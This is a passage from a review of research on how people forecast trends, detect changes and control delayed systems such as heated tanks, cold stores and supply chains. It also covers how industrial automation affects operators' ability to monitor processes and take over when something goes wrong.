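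Kusev and colleagues explain the results with anchoring, which means starting from a convenient number and adjusting it too little. In their model, a person who sees the whole graph starts from its average, and a person who sees it month by month starts from the latest value. The forecast is

forecast = W × A × (1 + 0.04x)

where A is the starting value, or anchor, W is a weight that reflects how well the way of viewing the data suits the task, and x is random noise with an average of zero. For the month-by-month groups W is 1, so apart from noise the model's forecast is just the latest value, £4,021. For the whole graph, A is £3,500 and W is about 1.05, which gives roughly £3,690. The correct forecast is £4,043.

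The model therefore includes no trend. Repeating the latest value works well one month ahead, when it is only £21 too low, but ten months ahead it would be £213 too low. An operator who wants to know the temperature in half an hour needs to use the trend, and the experiment did not test how well people do that.

The model's fit is also less impressive than it looks. Its predictions differed significantly from people's forecasts in 8 of 18 conditions without the noise term, and in none of them with it. But noise that averages zero should not change the average forecast, and it makes real differences harder to detect.

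Control rooms have rough equivalents of all three ways of seeing the data. A digital readout shows only the latest value. A trend chart that the operator has watched all shift is like the graph that grew month by month, and a chart opened after an alarm is like the complete graph. These results suggest that an operator who has watched the trend develop would forecast the next reading better than one who has just opened the same chart or one who has only a readout. The advantage is small, however, since the way people saw the data explained only about 2% of the variation in the size of their forecasting errors. People judged the average of a rising or falling series better when they saw all the data at once, so the most useful display depends on whether the operator needs the next reading or the average.

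### The latest value, random scatter and false certainty

Half of the people in the same experiment saw one extra month, in which earnings changed abruptly to £3,500. For those watching the rising series, this was a drop of more than £500. After the extra month, forecasts strayed further from the trend, and having seen the data month by month no longer helped.

Kusev and colleagues measured these errors against a trend line fitted to all 49 months. One odd month hardly moves such a line, which would still give a forecast of about £4,020. But when a series has always stayed within a few pounds of its trend, a sudden drop of £500 is probably not random variation, and a forecast near £3,500 could be reasonable. Whether to give the latest value so much weight depends on whether it is a fluke or something has changed. A plant operator who saw such a drop would want to know whether the sensor had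 failed before making a forecast.

People also add scatter to their forecasts. Kusev and colleagues took the 4% noise in the model from earlier work and found that it matched the spread of people's answers. It comes to about £150, some 50 times the scatter in the earnings themselves. Each person made only one forecast, so this figure mixes differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. Nigel Harvey reported in 1995 that individuals also become less consistent when a series is less predictable, although the best forecast for a noisy series is usually a smooth line. Random errors are easier to reduce than a shared bias. Averaging the forecasts of four people whose errors are independent halves the scatter, but if all four damp the trend, their average will damp it too.

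A forecast is more useful with a range around it. If the best guess for the heated tank is 76 °C and the alarm limit is 82 °C, the operator can relax if the temperature will almost certainly be within 3 degrees of the guess, but not if it could be 8 degrees out. People usually make such ranges too narrow. In a 1969 study, Alpert and Raiffa asked students to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values. About 40% of the ranges missed the true value, instead of the expected 2%. The students were guessing facts. Forecasting a series adds a difficulty, because the range should widen as one looks further ahead.

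In 1977, Tainsh studied a task closer to process control, asking people to predict how much process variables would vary. Their estimates were related to the spread of the points around a fitted line, but not to the estimates of a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model of the process with noisy measurements. If people judge uncertainty by the visible spread, a trend chart with little scatter will make them too sure of the future when the danger comes from something that has not happened yet.

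### When the process itself has changed

After a sudden drop like the one in the earnings series, the forecaster has to decide whether the process has changed. Massey and Wu studied this decision in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, using coloured balls. The source of the balls at first produced mostly red ones, but before each draw there was a small chance that it would switch to producing mostly blue. People saw ten balls in turn and estimated how likely it was that the switch had happened.

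Two facts about the source determine how strongly a blue ball should count. One is q, the chance of a switch before each draw. The other is d, how many times likelier a blue ball is after the switch than before it. If a switch is permanent and the first ball is blue, the odds that the source has switched are

odds = d × q / (1 − q)

When the source is stable and its signals are noisy (q = 1%, d = 1.5), one blue ball should raise the probability of a switch to only 1.5%, and three in a row to only about 7%. When the source is unstable and its signals are precise (q = 10%, d = 9), one blue ball should raise the probability to 50%, and two to 92%.

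Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* reports three experiments in which people most often overreacted when the source was stable and the signals were noisy, and most often underreacted when the source was unstable and the signals were precise. They call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the kind of system that produced them.

By this account, an operator of a steady plant with a noisy flow meter will tend to see changes that are not there, and may try to correct them. An operator of a batch plant that often changes state and has precise instruments will tend to be slow to accept a real change. The case safety engineers care about most, a rare fault that shows up clearly on a precise instrument, falls between these two patterns, and the results give no simple prediction for it.

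More recent work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Regime shift detection is also a common theme in brain research, and *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* describes a new experiment with 30 people that used the values of q and d above, among others. System neglect described their answers well. But people who drifted toward the average settings of the whole experiment would make much the same errors, so system neglect is less certain as an explanation than the errors themselves. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, examined whether people improve with practice and found that how much they learned varied with the kind of source. Experience may therefore help operators at some plants but not at others.

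### Is it sensible to expect trends to flatten?

Trend damping may not be a mistake. Harvey and Reimers argue that people have adapted to the trends they meet in life, most of which do not continue indefinitely. According to Kusev and colleagues, this argument rests partly on the finding that people damp steep trends but forecast more change than shallow trends imply. Simple anchoring does not predict this pattern. People seem to adjust every trend toward a typical one. Research on computer forecasting also offers some support. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie found that forecasts of business and economic series became more accurate at long range when the projected trend gradually flattened.

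The heated tank, whose temperature levels off after a valve change, is a good case for this argument. For a forecast h minutes ahead, made once the response has begun, the correct share of the straight-line change is

(1 − e^(−h/τ)) / (h/τ)

With the tank's time constant, τ, of 20 minutes, the true change is 79% of the straight-line change over the next 10 minutes, 63% over 20 and 43% over 40. A person who damps trends by habit will therefore forecast more accurately than one who extends them in a straight line. But damping by habit doesn't adjust for the time constant or for how far ahead the forecast is, and the right amount of damping depends on both.

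Expecting a trend to weaken is a mistake when a vessel is filling at a constant rate. If the level is at 60%, rises by 1 percentage point a minute and must not pass 90%, the operator has 30 minutes before it reaches the limit. An operator who expects the level to rise at only two-thirds of that rate will think there are 45 minutes.

In the runaway reactor, a straight-line forecast is already too low, and damping makes the error larger. A person who at the start expects 70% of the present trend to continue will forecast a deviation of about 8 °C in ten minutes, half the true figure. If people do damp steep trends most, they will also damp this one more as it gets steeper.

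The habit can therefore reduce the average error over a mixture of ordinary trends, which may be why people have it. But operators are in the control room partly to deal with unusual trends. A habit that slightly improves their forecasts of a thousand harmless trends but makes them predict one runaway much too late is bad for them, even if it lowers their average error.

### Air traffic controllers and process operators

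Most participants in these experiments had no special skill at forecasting, unlike air traffic controllers, who spend their working day judging where aircraft will be. Davison Reynolds tested ten French trainee controllers who had finished training and were within two months of their final certification test. Two aircraft moved across a screen on crossing paths, and the trainees had to mark where one would be when the other crossed its path. They did this three times in each of 60 scenarios.

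When the aircraft flew at constant speed, the average error was close to zero. When it accelerated, the trainees generally placed it too far back, as Gottsdanker's subjects had done with moving lines. The average error was largest when the aircraft accelerated slowly, more than twice the error with fast acceleration, perhaps because the trainees did not notice that it was speeding up. Davison Reynolds puts this largest error at about 1.5 nautical miles on a typical radar display, although the scale given for the screen makes it nearer 1.2. Either figure is a large part of the 3 nautical miles that controllers must keep between aircraft near airports.

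When the aircraft started at a slow or medium speed, the trainees' errors were still mostly much smaller than those of a forecast that assumed constant speed. At high starting speeds, they were about the same. Davison Reynolds suggests that training with feedback may have taught controllers to allow for acceleration. That is plausible, but the experiment had no untrained comparison group, and Jagacinski's subjects, who were not controllers, had also used acceleration to some extent.

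The trainees' average error for decelerating aircraft was small only because they placed the aircraft too far ahead in short-range forecasts and too far back in long-range ones, and these errors cancelled out. Earlier studies had found that errors grow as people forecast further ahead, but the trainees' individual forecasts varied so much that their errors did not grow reliably, even up to about 80 seconds ahead. The simulation ran at about ten times the speed of a real radar display.

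The difficulty of predicting changing speeds may matter outside the laboratory. To reduce noise, some airports have tried approaches in which aircraft descend and slow continuously, without the usual stretches of level flight at constant speed. In field tests, fewer aircraft could land in a given time. Davison Reynolds suggests this may be partly because controllers found the aircraft's movements hard to predict.

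Process operators are almost absent from this research. The "human operator" in the title of Kobatake's paper is an engineer's term for a person doing a control task, not someone who runs a plant. The recent experiments on system neglect used coloured balls. One exception is Spencer's 1961 study, in which process operators estimated averages from varying plant readings. Their estimates were fairly accurate, though errors grew with the number of readings and with the scatter. When Spencer included an outlier, operators differed widely in how they treated it, but most gave it too little weight. In Kusev's online panel, by contrast, a single odd value shifted forecasts a lot. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people who work with real instruments may have learned that one strange reading is often an instrument error.

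## Acting on a system that answers late: experiments on delayed feedback from the 1980s

In the forecasting experiments, people's actions did not affect the quantity they were forecasting, whereas operators have usually just acted on the quantity they need to forecast. If an operator opened a steam valve ten minutes ago, only part of the effect has reached the thermometer. To predict the temperature, the operator has to combine the reading with a memory of recent valve moves and an idea of how much of their effect is still to come. The display normally shows only the reading. Experiments on how people cope with this go back to the 1960s. In the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers mostly studied it by giving people a simulated system to run.

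### One overcorrection, minute by minute

Suppose the operator of the heated tank has the controller in manual and wants to raise the temperature from 60 °C to 70 °C. Each percentage point of valve opening eventually adds 2 °C, so the operator should open the valve by 5 points and wait. This operator knows the 2 °C figure but ignores the 5-minute dead time and the 20-minute time constant. Every ten minutes, the operator compares the reading with 70 °C and moves the valve by half a point for each degree of difference.

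| Minute | Reading | Valve move (points) | Total opening above the start | Where the temperature would settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 °C | +5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 °C |
| 10 | 62.2 °C | +3.9 | 8.9 | 77.8 °C |
| 20 | 67.0 °C | +1.5 | 10.4 | 80.8 °C |
| 30 | 71.9 °C | −1.0 | 9.4 | 78.9 °C |
| 40 | 75.0 °C | −2.5 | 7.0 | 73.9 °C |
| 50 | 75.4 °C | −2.7 | 4.2 | 68.5 °C |
| 60 | 73.6 °C | −1.8 | 2.4 | 64.9 °C |
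| 70 | 70.8 °C | −0.4 | 2.0 | 64.1 °C |

The first move was exactly right. At minute 10 the tank is still 7.8 °C short, and although the first move will make up the whole shortfall, the operator corrects for it again. By minute 20 the valve is open more than twice as far as it should be. The temperature peaks at 75.8 °C in minute 45, 15 minutes after the operator began closing the valve, and then falls to 66.7 °C in minute 95. If the operator had left the valve alone after the first move, the tank would have been within half a degree of 70 °C by minute 65.

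Novices at the water bath in the 1960s produced these same swings. The example shows that an operator can cause them without misjudging the valve's strength, just by forgetting that earlier moves have not yet had their full effect. The operator can avoid them by subtracting from the visible gap whatever those moves will still close. At minute 10, that leaves no gap to correct, so no further move is needed.

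### The cold store

The best-known laboratory version of this task comes from Bamberg in Germany, where Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner (1987), in *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System*, put people in charge of a simulated cold store. Most people could not manage it, even though it had only one control and one temperature.

Rosa, Dahlstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation*, used the same task and give its instructions. The participant plays a supermarket manager whose refrigeration has broken down. A regulator with settings from 0 to 200 still works, and a higher setting means a higher temperature, but its numbers do not match those on the thermometer. The manager has to find out how they are related and bring the store to 4 °C. The temperature responds late and not in proportion to the setting. Andresen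 and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, point out that the temperature also changes when nobody touches the regulator, so someone who keeps adjusting it has trouble telling the effects of the last adjustment from other changes.

Only about 20% of the original participants coped with the task. Güss and Dörner (2011), in *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, found about the same share when they repeated the experiment in five countries. They sorted participants into four groups by how they used the regulator. Adaptors watched the temperature, waited before acting, and then made gradual counterbalancing changes. Cautious participants constantly made small changes and did not notice the delay. Changers began with very high and very low settings, saw that this failed, and tried something else around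 the middle of the session. Oscillators moved the regulator from one extreme to the other until the end, and the temperature swung in response. German and American participants were more often adaptors, and Indian, Filipino and Brazilian participants were more often oscillators.

Rosa and colleagues gave 478 airline pilots eight minutes to do the task. The pilots succeeded if the temperature stayed within 0.4 °C of the target for roughly the last 50 seconds, and 61% failed.

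| How the pilot used the regulator | Pilots | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor | 143 | 116 |
| Cautious | 169 | 19 |
| Changer | 52 | 7 |
| Oscillator | 17 | 0 |
| No agreed pattern | 97 | 44 |

The gap between adaptors and everyone else is partly circular, because the people who classified the pilots worked from graphs that showed the temperature as well as the settings, and reaching the target early was part of the description of an adaptor. The poor result for cautious pilots also depends on the narrow band. Rosa and colleagues concede that someone who keeps nudging the control may never hit the exact temperature, and in a real cold store small swings around 4 °C would spoil nothing. The result for oscillators does not depend on the width of the band.

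### Late reports from a fire

In the cold store, actions are slow to take effect. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied what happens when reports also arrive late. His participants played a fire chief at a command post, who learns of forest fires from a spotter plane, sends out fire-fighting units and gets reports back from them. Even with instant reports, the chief has to think ahead, because the fire grows while the units travel, and enough units for the current fire will be too few when they arrive.

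In experiments published in 1991, Brehmer and Allard delayed the reports from the firefighting units, and people fought the fires markedly less well. They could have compensated by letting the units decide for themselves, since a unit beside the fire doesn't have to wait for reports, but they did not compensate in this way.

In a plant, the equivalent of the late report is a slow laboratory analysis. If an operator moves a valve and waits ten minutes to see the result, it makes no difference whether the delay is in the pipework or in the laboratory, but the location does matter when the operator needs to detect a disturbance. An operator with a fast sensor and a slow valve can see the disturbance as it starts, whereas one who relies on a slow analysis sees only an earlier state of the plant.

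### Orders already placed

John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, measured how much of the pipeline people take into account. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), which became a much-cited journal article in 1989, analysed the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, and deliveries take at least three weeks. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight.

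Sterman analyzed 11 games played by 44 people, including MIT students and senior executives. Customer orders rose by four cases, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Stocks ran out, then piled up, in a cycle of about 21 weeks. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used no more information than the players had.

He then fitted each player's orders to a formula:

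orders = expected demand + α × (S′ − S − β × SL)

S is the stock in hand, and SL is the supply line, meaning what the player has ordered but not yet received. S′ is the total the player aims for, and α is the share of the shortfall the player orders each week. β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account, ranging from 0 for a player who ignores undelivered orders to 1 for a player who counts them all.

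The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. With the same weight, the operator of the heated tank would allow for only 2.6 of the 7.8 degrees still to come at minute 10, and would open the valve by another 2.6 points when it should stay where it is.

One factory player, on a team called Grizzly, had a β of zero and an α of 0.65. When stock ran short, this player ordered about two-thirds of the missing amount, and did so again in each of the next two weeks before the first delivery arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later climbed to 69. On the Suds team, the factory player counted the whole supply line and corrected about a third of the shortfall each week. This player received more variable orders from the distributor than Grizzly's did, but the player's own orders varied less than the distributor's.

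After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had been ordering. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought a better forecast of demand would have improved their results. Sterman argues that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. In this game, then, players most needed to anticipate the effect of their own orders.

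The beer game has a weakness as evidence, because each player's results also depend on the other three players' decisions. Sterman had already run an experiment without this problem, which he describes in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989). Each of the 49 participants, who again included executives as well as students and professional economists, ran the industry that makes machinery for a whole economy and decided how much new production capacity to order. The screen showed everything, including orders already placed, and participants had no time limit. Outside demand rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and stayed there.

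The score was the average gap between demand and capacity. The best possible score was 19, and participants averaged 591, or 31 times the optimum. Excluding one person's score of 8,229 lowers that ratio to about 23. Even the best participant scored four times the optimum, and only four of the 49 had the system back in balance by the end.

In 27 of the 49 trials, the estimated weight on orders already placed (the supply line) was zero or not statistically significant. A weight that is not statistically significant may still differ from zero, so Sterman's conclusion that most people ignored the supply line altogether is too strong. The average weight across all participants was 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the visible shortfall. As the theory predicts, people who put less weight on the supply line and reacted more strongly to the shortfall got worse scores.

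### Actions that change the demand

Besides the delay, the economy in this experiment had a feedback loop. The machinery industry needs machines itself, so an order for more capacity adds to the demand that the capacity is supposed to meet. When Sterman ran the average participant's ordering rule on a computer, it produced the familiar boom and bust. When he cut the link from orders to demand, the same rule restored balance quickly and without oscillating, so the delay alone did not cause people's poor results.

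The overcorrected tank behaves similarly. Its temperature swings shrink, from almost 6 °C above the target to about 3 °C below it, and the operator eventually reaches the target. The task would be harder if opening the valve also lowered the steam pressure, because the operator would see less heating than expected and open the valve further.

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied this kind of side effect. MIT students adjusted production over 30 steps to keep an inventory near zero. Part of sales depended on their own production, with a strength from −0.6 to +0.6 and a delay of zero, two or four steps. Diehl told them both values before each trial. Nine people completed all 13 conditions.

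Diehl scored each trial by dividing the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average score was 0.70 with no side effect, about 0.6 with a side effect of strength 0.3 in either direction, and just under 0.5 with strength 0.6. Costs were within 50% of the optimum in 41% of trials, but in four trials they were more than 100 times the optimum.

The length of the delay made no difference, which seems to contradict the earlier findings. However, only the side effect on sales was delayed, while production reached the inventory immediately. With nine participants, Diehl could also have missed a moderate effect. In a follow-up study, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) found that people did worse with longer delays and with stronger feedback.

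### A level does not follow its inflow

People also make mistakes when there is no delay and nothing to control. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman gave people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most customers entered and when the most left, but fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest.

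The shop works like a bathtub with the tap on and the plug out. The water rises as long as more flows in than out, so it peaks when the falling inflow drops to match the outflow. Many people instead place the peak where the inflow is greatest, or where it exceeds the outflow by the most. They assume that the level has the same shape over time as the flow that feeds it. Cronin and colleagues tried tables and bar charts in place of line graphs, fewer numbers, more familiar settings and stronger incentives, but people still made the error in every case.

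A process plant has many tanks that fill and drain like bathtubs. Suppose one drains at a steady 10 litres a minute. The inflow starts at the same rate, climbs steadily to 16 litres a minute over 20 minutes, then falls steadily back to 10 over the next 20. The tank gains 60 litres while the inflow is rising and another 60 while it is falling. If the tank had room for 100 litres at the start, it overflows after about 28 minutes, more than 8 minutes after the inflow began to fall. An operator who expected the level to follow the inflow would have relaxed at minute 20.

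Heat accumulates in the same way. In the overcorrected tank, the operator began closing the steam valve at minute 30, but the temperature kept rising until minute 45. Dead time accounts for only five of those 15 minutes. During the other ten, the steam was bringing in less heat than before but still more than the outgoing liquid carried away. An operator who does not realize this will conclude that the cut was too small and make another.

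### Why people overcorrect

The simplest explanation, that people did not know about the delay, is probably right for the cold store, where nobody told them about it and most acted too often to discover it. It does not explain the results of Sterman's machinery-industry experiment, where the screen showed pending orders, or Diehl's, where participants knew the length and strength of the side effect.

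Perhaps people misunderstand how the system works. The beer players' sketches support this, because players who believe that customers caused the swings have no reason to examine their own orders. Sterman thinks people carry over a rule that works well elsewhere, which is to keep acting until the goal is reached. It works for hammering a nail because each blow takes effect at once, so there are no delayed effects to keep track of. People don't follow the rule in restaurants, where they would keep ordering dinners until the first one came, but many have burned a meal on an electric cooker because the ring stayed hot after they turned it off.

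Limited attention may also play a part. Time pressure alone cannot be the explanation, since the people running the machinery industry had none. But even someone who knows that effects are pending has to work out how large they are and when they will arrive, and the answer can feel wrong, because the right moment to stop ordering may come when the shortage is at its worst. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) reports that participants' explanations of their decisions showed they were aware of what made the task complex but still could not deal with it. Sterman's β cannot distinguish forgetting from not knowing how to respond, because it will be equally low for a player who forgets the pending orders and for one who remembers them but does not know what to do about them.

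### Practice, instruction and displays

People do improve with practice. Diehl's participants scored higher in later trials, and so did participants in Paich and Sterman's *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), who ran a simulated market repeatedly. But the harder versions of that market lowered the results of experienced players as much as those of new ones. The experienced players had adjusted their habits enough to raise their average results without coming to understand the system.

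Sterman gives drinking alcohol as an example of a delay that most people learn to allow for. Beginners keep drinking because the last drink has not yet taken effect, and the next morning they realize they drank too much. They learn from this because the effect comes within hours, is memorable and has an obvious cause. A slow process is harder to learn from. One swing of the overcorrected tank takes about an hour and a half, so an operator would see five in a shift, mixed with other disturbances, and might hand over to a colleague before the last one settled.

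Explaining how a system works was not enough in Sterman's or Diehl's experiments. Lectures did help Attwood's papermakers, perhaps because the papermakers got one usable fact about timing, while the participants at MIT got a full description and had to work out their own rule from it.

The evidence that displays help is weak. In the 2002 study, people failed to cope under either of the two display formats. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a 1999 review, found that task difficulty usually mattered and that the evidence on displays as decision aids was still disputed. In a later version of the beer game, letting players see the stocks held along the chain reduced the swings somewhat, but players still underweighted their supply lines.

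Andresen and Schmid suggest that a graph of past values might spare people from remembering those values, leaving more attention for the decision, or might help them discover the rule that governs the system. Taking the graph away for a second task would distinguish the two explanations, because only people who had learned the rule would keep the benefit. The difference matters to an operator whenever a screen fails or doesn't show the useful trend.

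### From students to trained operators

Most of the participants were students, and all of them were new to the system. The executives in Sterman's samples and the pilots who ran the cold store at least had experience of slow or complicated systems. About 30% of the pilots were adaptors, whereas roughly 20% of people coped in the original study. Rosa and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots are better at such tasks, but the two studies measured slightly different things, and neither compared pilots directly with other people. Adaptors had spent longer in aviation than oscillators, but the pilots' strategies accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their years of experience.

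Eight minutes with an unfamiliar regulator is weak evidence of how someone controls a furnace they have run for ten years. Experienced operators know roughly how far to move a valve and how long to wait, so they seldom have to work out from scratch what is still in the pipeline. Attwood's night on the paper machine is still the better evidence that professionals overcorrect.

An operator's experience also reflects how the plant usually behaves. If scale builds up on the steam coil or a sensor becomes sluggish, the tank responds more slowly than it used to. An operator who waits the usual time, sees too little change and opens the valve further is making the same mistake as the beginner in the cold store, but has reason to trust the habit because it has worked for years.

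## When operators became monitors: automation and the loss of anticipation from the 1980s

By the early 1980s, automatic controllers had taken over most of the valve-turning that the early researchers studied. Few operators still learned from manual control how far to open a steam valve and how long to wait. Instead, operators watched the controllers and took over when something went wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, who had recorded the steelworks power controllers thinking aloud, believed that this arrangement undermined itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out her case, and much of the later research tests parts of it.

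### Why watching does not prepare people to take over

Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The rest usually includes abnormal situations, because nobody can specify them in advance. Operators therefore remain mainly for rare, difficult cases. Bainbridge asks what they need to handle those cases, and whether watching the process provides it.

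One skill operators need is judging how far to move a valve, and when. This skill fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may make the process swing as a beginner does. If the temperature then fails to respond as expected, the operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last valve move was wrong.

The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to work out a response to a new situation. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they gain this kind by acting and seeing the results, so lessons alone are a poor substitute. Many of the operators who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. She reports a concern that the plants relied on those earlier skills, which the next generation of operators would not have.

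The steelworks controllers also built up a current picture of the plant as they worked, made up of remembered facts and predictions. This picture takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide on very little information.

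This matters most when something is already wrong. The usual actions may not work, so the operator taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Bainbridge argues that if operators only watch for trouble and call a more experienced colleague when they find it, the colleague will be out of practice too. She also cites studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, in which even motivated people could not keep up effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the vigilance problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check those decisions as they happen, and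 the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so those running the most successful systems may need the most training. She suggests letting operators control by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

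The paper contains almost no measurements, and some of its premises are stronger than others. Bainbridge calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible", which goes beyond the evidence, since a control room with telephone calls, product changes and minor alarms is much busier than a vigilance experiment. She accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The operator's missing picture of the process also matters less where the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Even in a slow process, though, the operator has that time only after learning that something is wrong, and a good automatic controller can delay that discovery for hours.

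### The cooling valve that runs out

Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the failure is beyond control. In the earlier example of the heated tank, the steam valve masked the effect of colder liquid coming in by opening to make up for it.

Suppose cooling water holds a heat-producing reactor at 70 °C. Deposits begin to build up on the cooling surface (fouling), so the same flow of water removes less heat. The cooling valve starts at 50% open, and the controller compensates by opening it a further half a percentage point each minute.

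| Minute | Reactor temperature | Valve opening | Minutes until fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 °C | 50% | 100 |
| 40 | 70 °C | 70% | 60 |
| 80 | 70 °C | 90% | 20 |
| 100 | 70 °C, beginning to rise | 100% | 0 |

As with the tank, the temperature trend gives no warning. The useful calculation is the controller's remaining capacity divided by the rate at which it is being used up:

minutes left = (100 − valve opening) / (opening per minute)

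If it takes 30 minutes to bring a standby cooler into service, the operator has to start by minute 70, when the valve is 85% open and the temperature is still perfect. A high-temperature alarm will not sound until some time after minute 100.

The shrinking margin matters even if the fouling stops. Suppose a warmer delivery of raw material requires the valve to open another 15 points. At the start, this would have taken the valve to 65%, and nobody would have noticed. At minute 80 the valve has only 10 points left, so the temperature rises at once, and the operator will probably blame the delivery.

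Switching to manual is also risky. At minute 90 the valve is 95% open. An operator who takes over and sets it to 50%, where it has worked for years, removes nearly half of the opening that was holding the temperature down. The machinemen and ovenmen of the 1960s knew tables of settings like this from memory. Hidden fouling makes such a table wrong with no sign on the temperature display.

Even the valve's trend can be too reassuring. Each extra litre of water usually removes less heat than the one before, so a controller compensating for steady fouling would tend to open the valve faster and faster. A straight line through the recent valve positions would then overestimate the time left before the valve is fully open.

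Bainbridge's remedy is to have the automatic system monitor for unusual movements of this kind too. An alarm at 80% valve opening would sound at minute 60, with 40 minutes left. But valves also open wide for harmless reasons, so a plant with hundreds of them could produce many warnings.

She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. A 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, reviewed in Gawron's *Is Something Wrong?* (2019), shows how much this matters. Pilots in a simulator had to notice autopilot failures during the final approach to landing. When the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, they missed 5 of 216 failures. When it stopped working, which has no visible effect until the aircraft needs correcting, they missed 39 of 216. Without a caution light, they took 15.7 seconds on average to notice that it had stopped, compared with 7.2 seconds for the drift.

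### Do people notice more when they are in control?

If controlling a process keeps a person's knowledge of it fresh, people should detect a fault sooner when they are controlling than when they are watching. In the 1970s the evidence for this was mixed. Young had found that people watching someone else control a simple system took two to five times as long to notice a change in it as the person in control. Ephrath found that people in a simulated landing detected failures faster and missed fewer on the part of the task they were only monitoring.

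In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested whether people detect changes in a system better when they control it or when they monitor it. Five people either used a control stick to make a cursor follow a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. They had to report occasional sudden changes in how the cursor responded to control inputs. They reported the changes faster when they controlled the cursor themselves, though slightly less accurately. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse in both conditions.

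Wickens and Kessel gave two reasons why control should help. People who know what command they have just given can predict the result more exactly, so they are more likely to notice a wrong one. They can also feel their own hand adapting. If a person adapts quickly and completely to a change, the cursor follows the target as well as before and the screen looks normal, but the hand moves differently. Similarly, only the valve had changed in the fouled cooler, and a person turning it by hand would know that it was taking more and more water to hold 70 °C.

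A later experiment gave less support to the idea that feeling one's own hand move helps in detecting changes. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted movement with one that did not. They expected people using the stick without resistance to detect fewer changes, but this did not happen. Knowing one's own commands may be enough, without much feeling in the hand.

*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) bears directly on Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. In its experiment, 18 people controlled or monitored a similar display, and the controllers detected changes faster and more accurately. People who had practised controlling were also better at monitoring afterwards, but practice at monitoring did not help people who then had to control. This is good evidence that people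 who have only monitored lack something that former manual operators have, at least in tasks where events unfold in seconds.

A 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, however, supported Ephrath's result. In it, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. They took longer to detect failures in a direction they were steering by hand than in one the autopilot was handling, and they missed failures only in directions they were steering themselves. In 1981 William Rouse suggested that controlling helps a person detect a fault if it supplies clues to the fault and leaves the person enough attention to use them. Otherwise it just adds work. This would explain both sets of results, because steering a cursor meets both conditions and landing an aircraft without seeing the runway may not.

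A plant operator cannot run hundreds of control loops by hand, so it matters how well people watch some things while working on others. In a study that Parasuraman and colleagues summarised in 1996, people did two tasks by hand while also dealing with engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when the engine task was also manual, but less than 40% when it was automated and they only had to monitor it. Pilots did better at monitoring, but still detected less than 60%.

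The effect of a second task on monitoring also depends on the kind of task. Wickens and Kessel found in 1980 that mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, while an additional tracking task did not. For people controlling the system themselves, the extra tracking did the harm instead. They concluded that automation may shift a person's workload without reducing it. Control-room staff do a good deal of arithmetic and planning, so their other work on a quiet shift may interfere with monitoring.

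### Trust in a simulated pasteurizer

A monitor must also decide whether to take over at all. John Lee, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied this decision with a simulated juice pasteurization plant, which is much closer to process control than a cursor on a screen. Participants had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it. They could leave pumps and heating on automatic or run them by hand, and the experimenters made some of the equipment unreliable.

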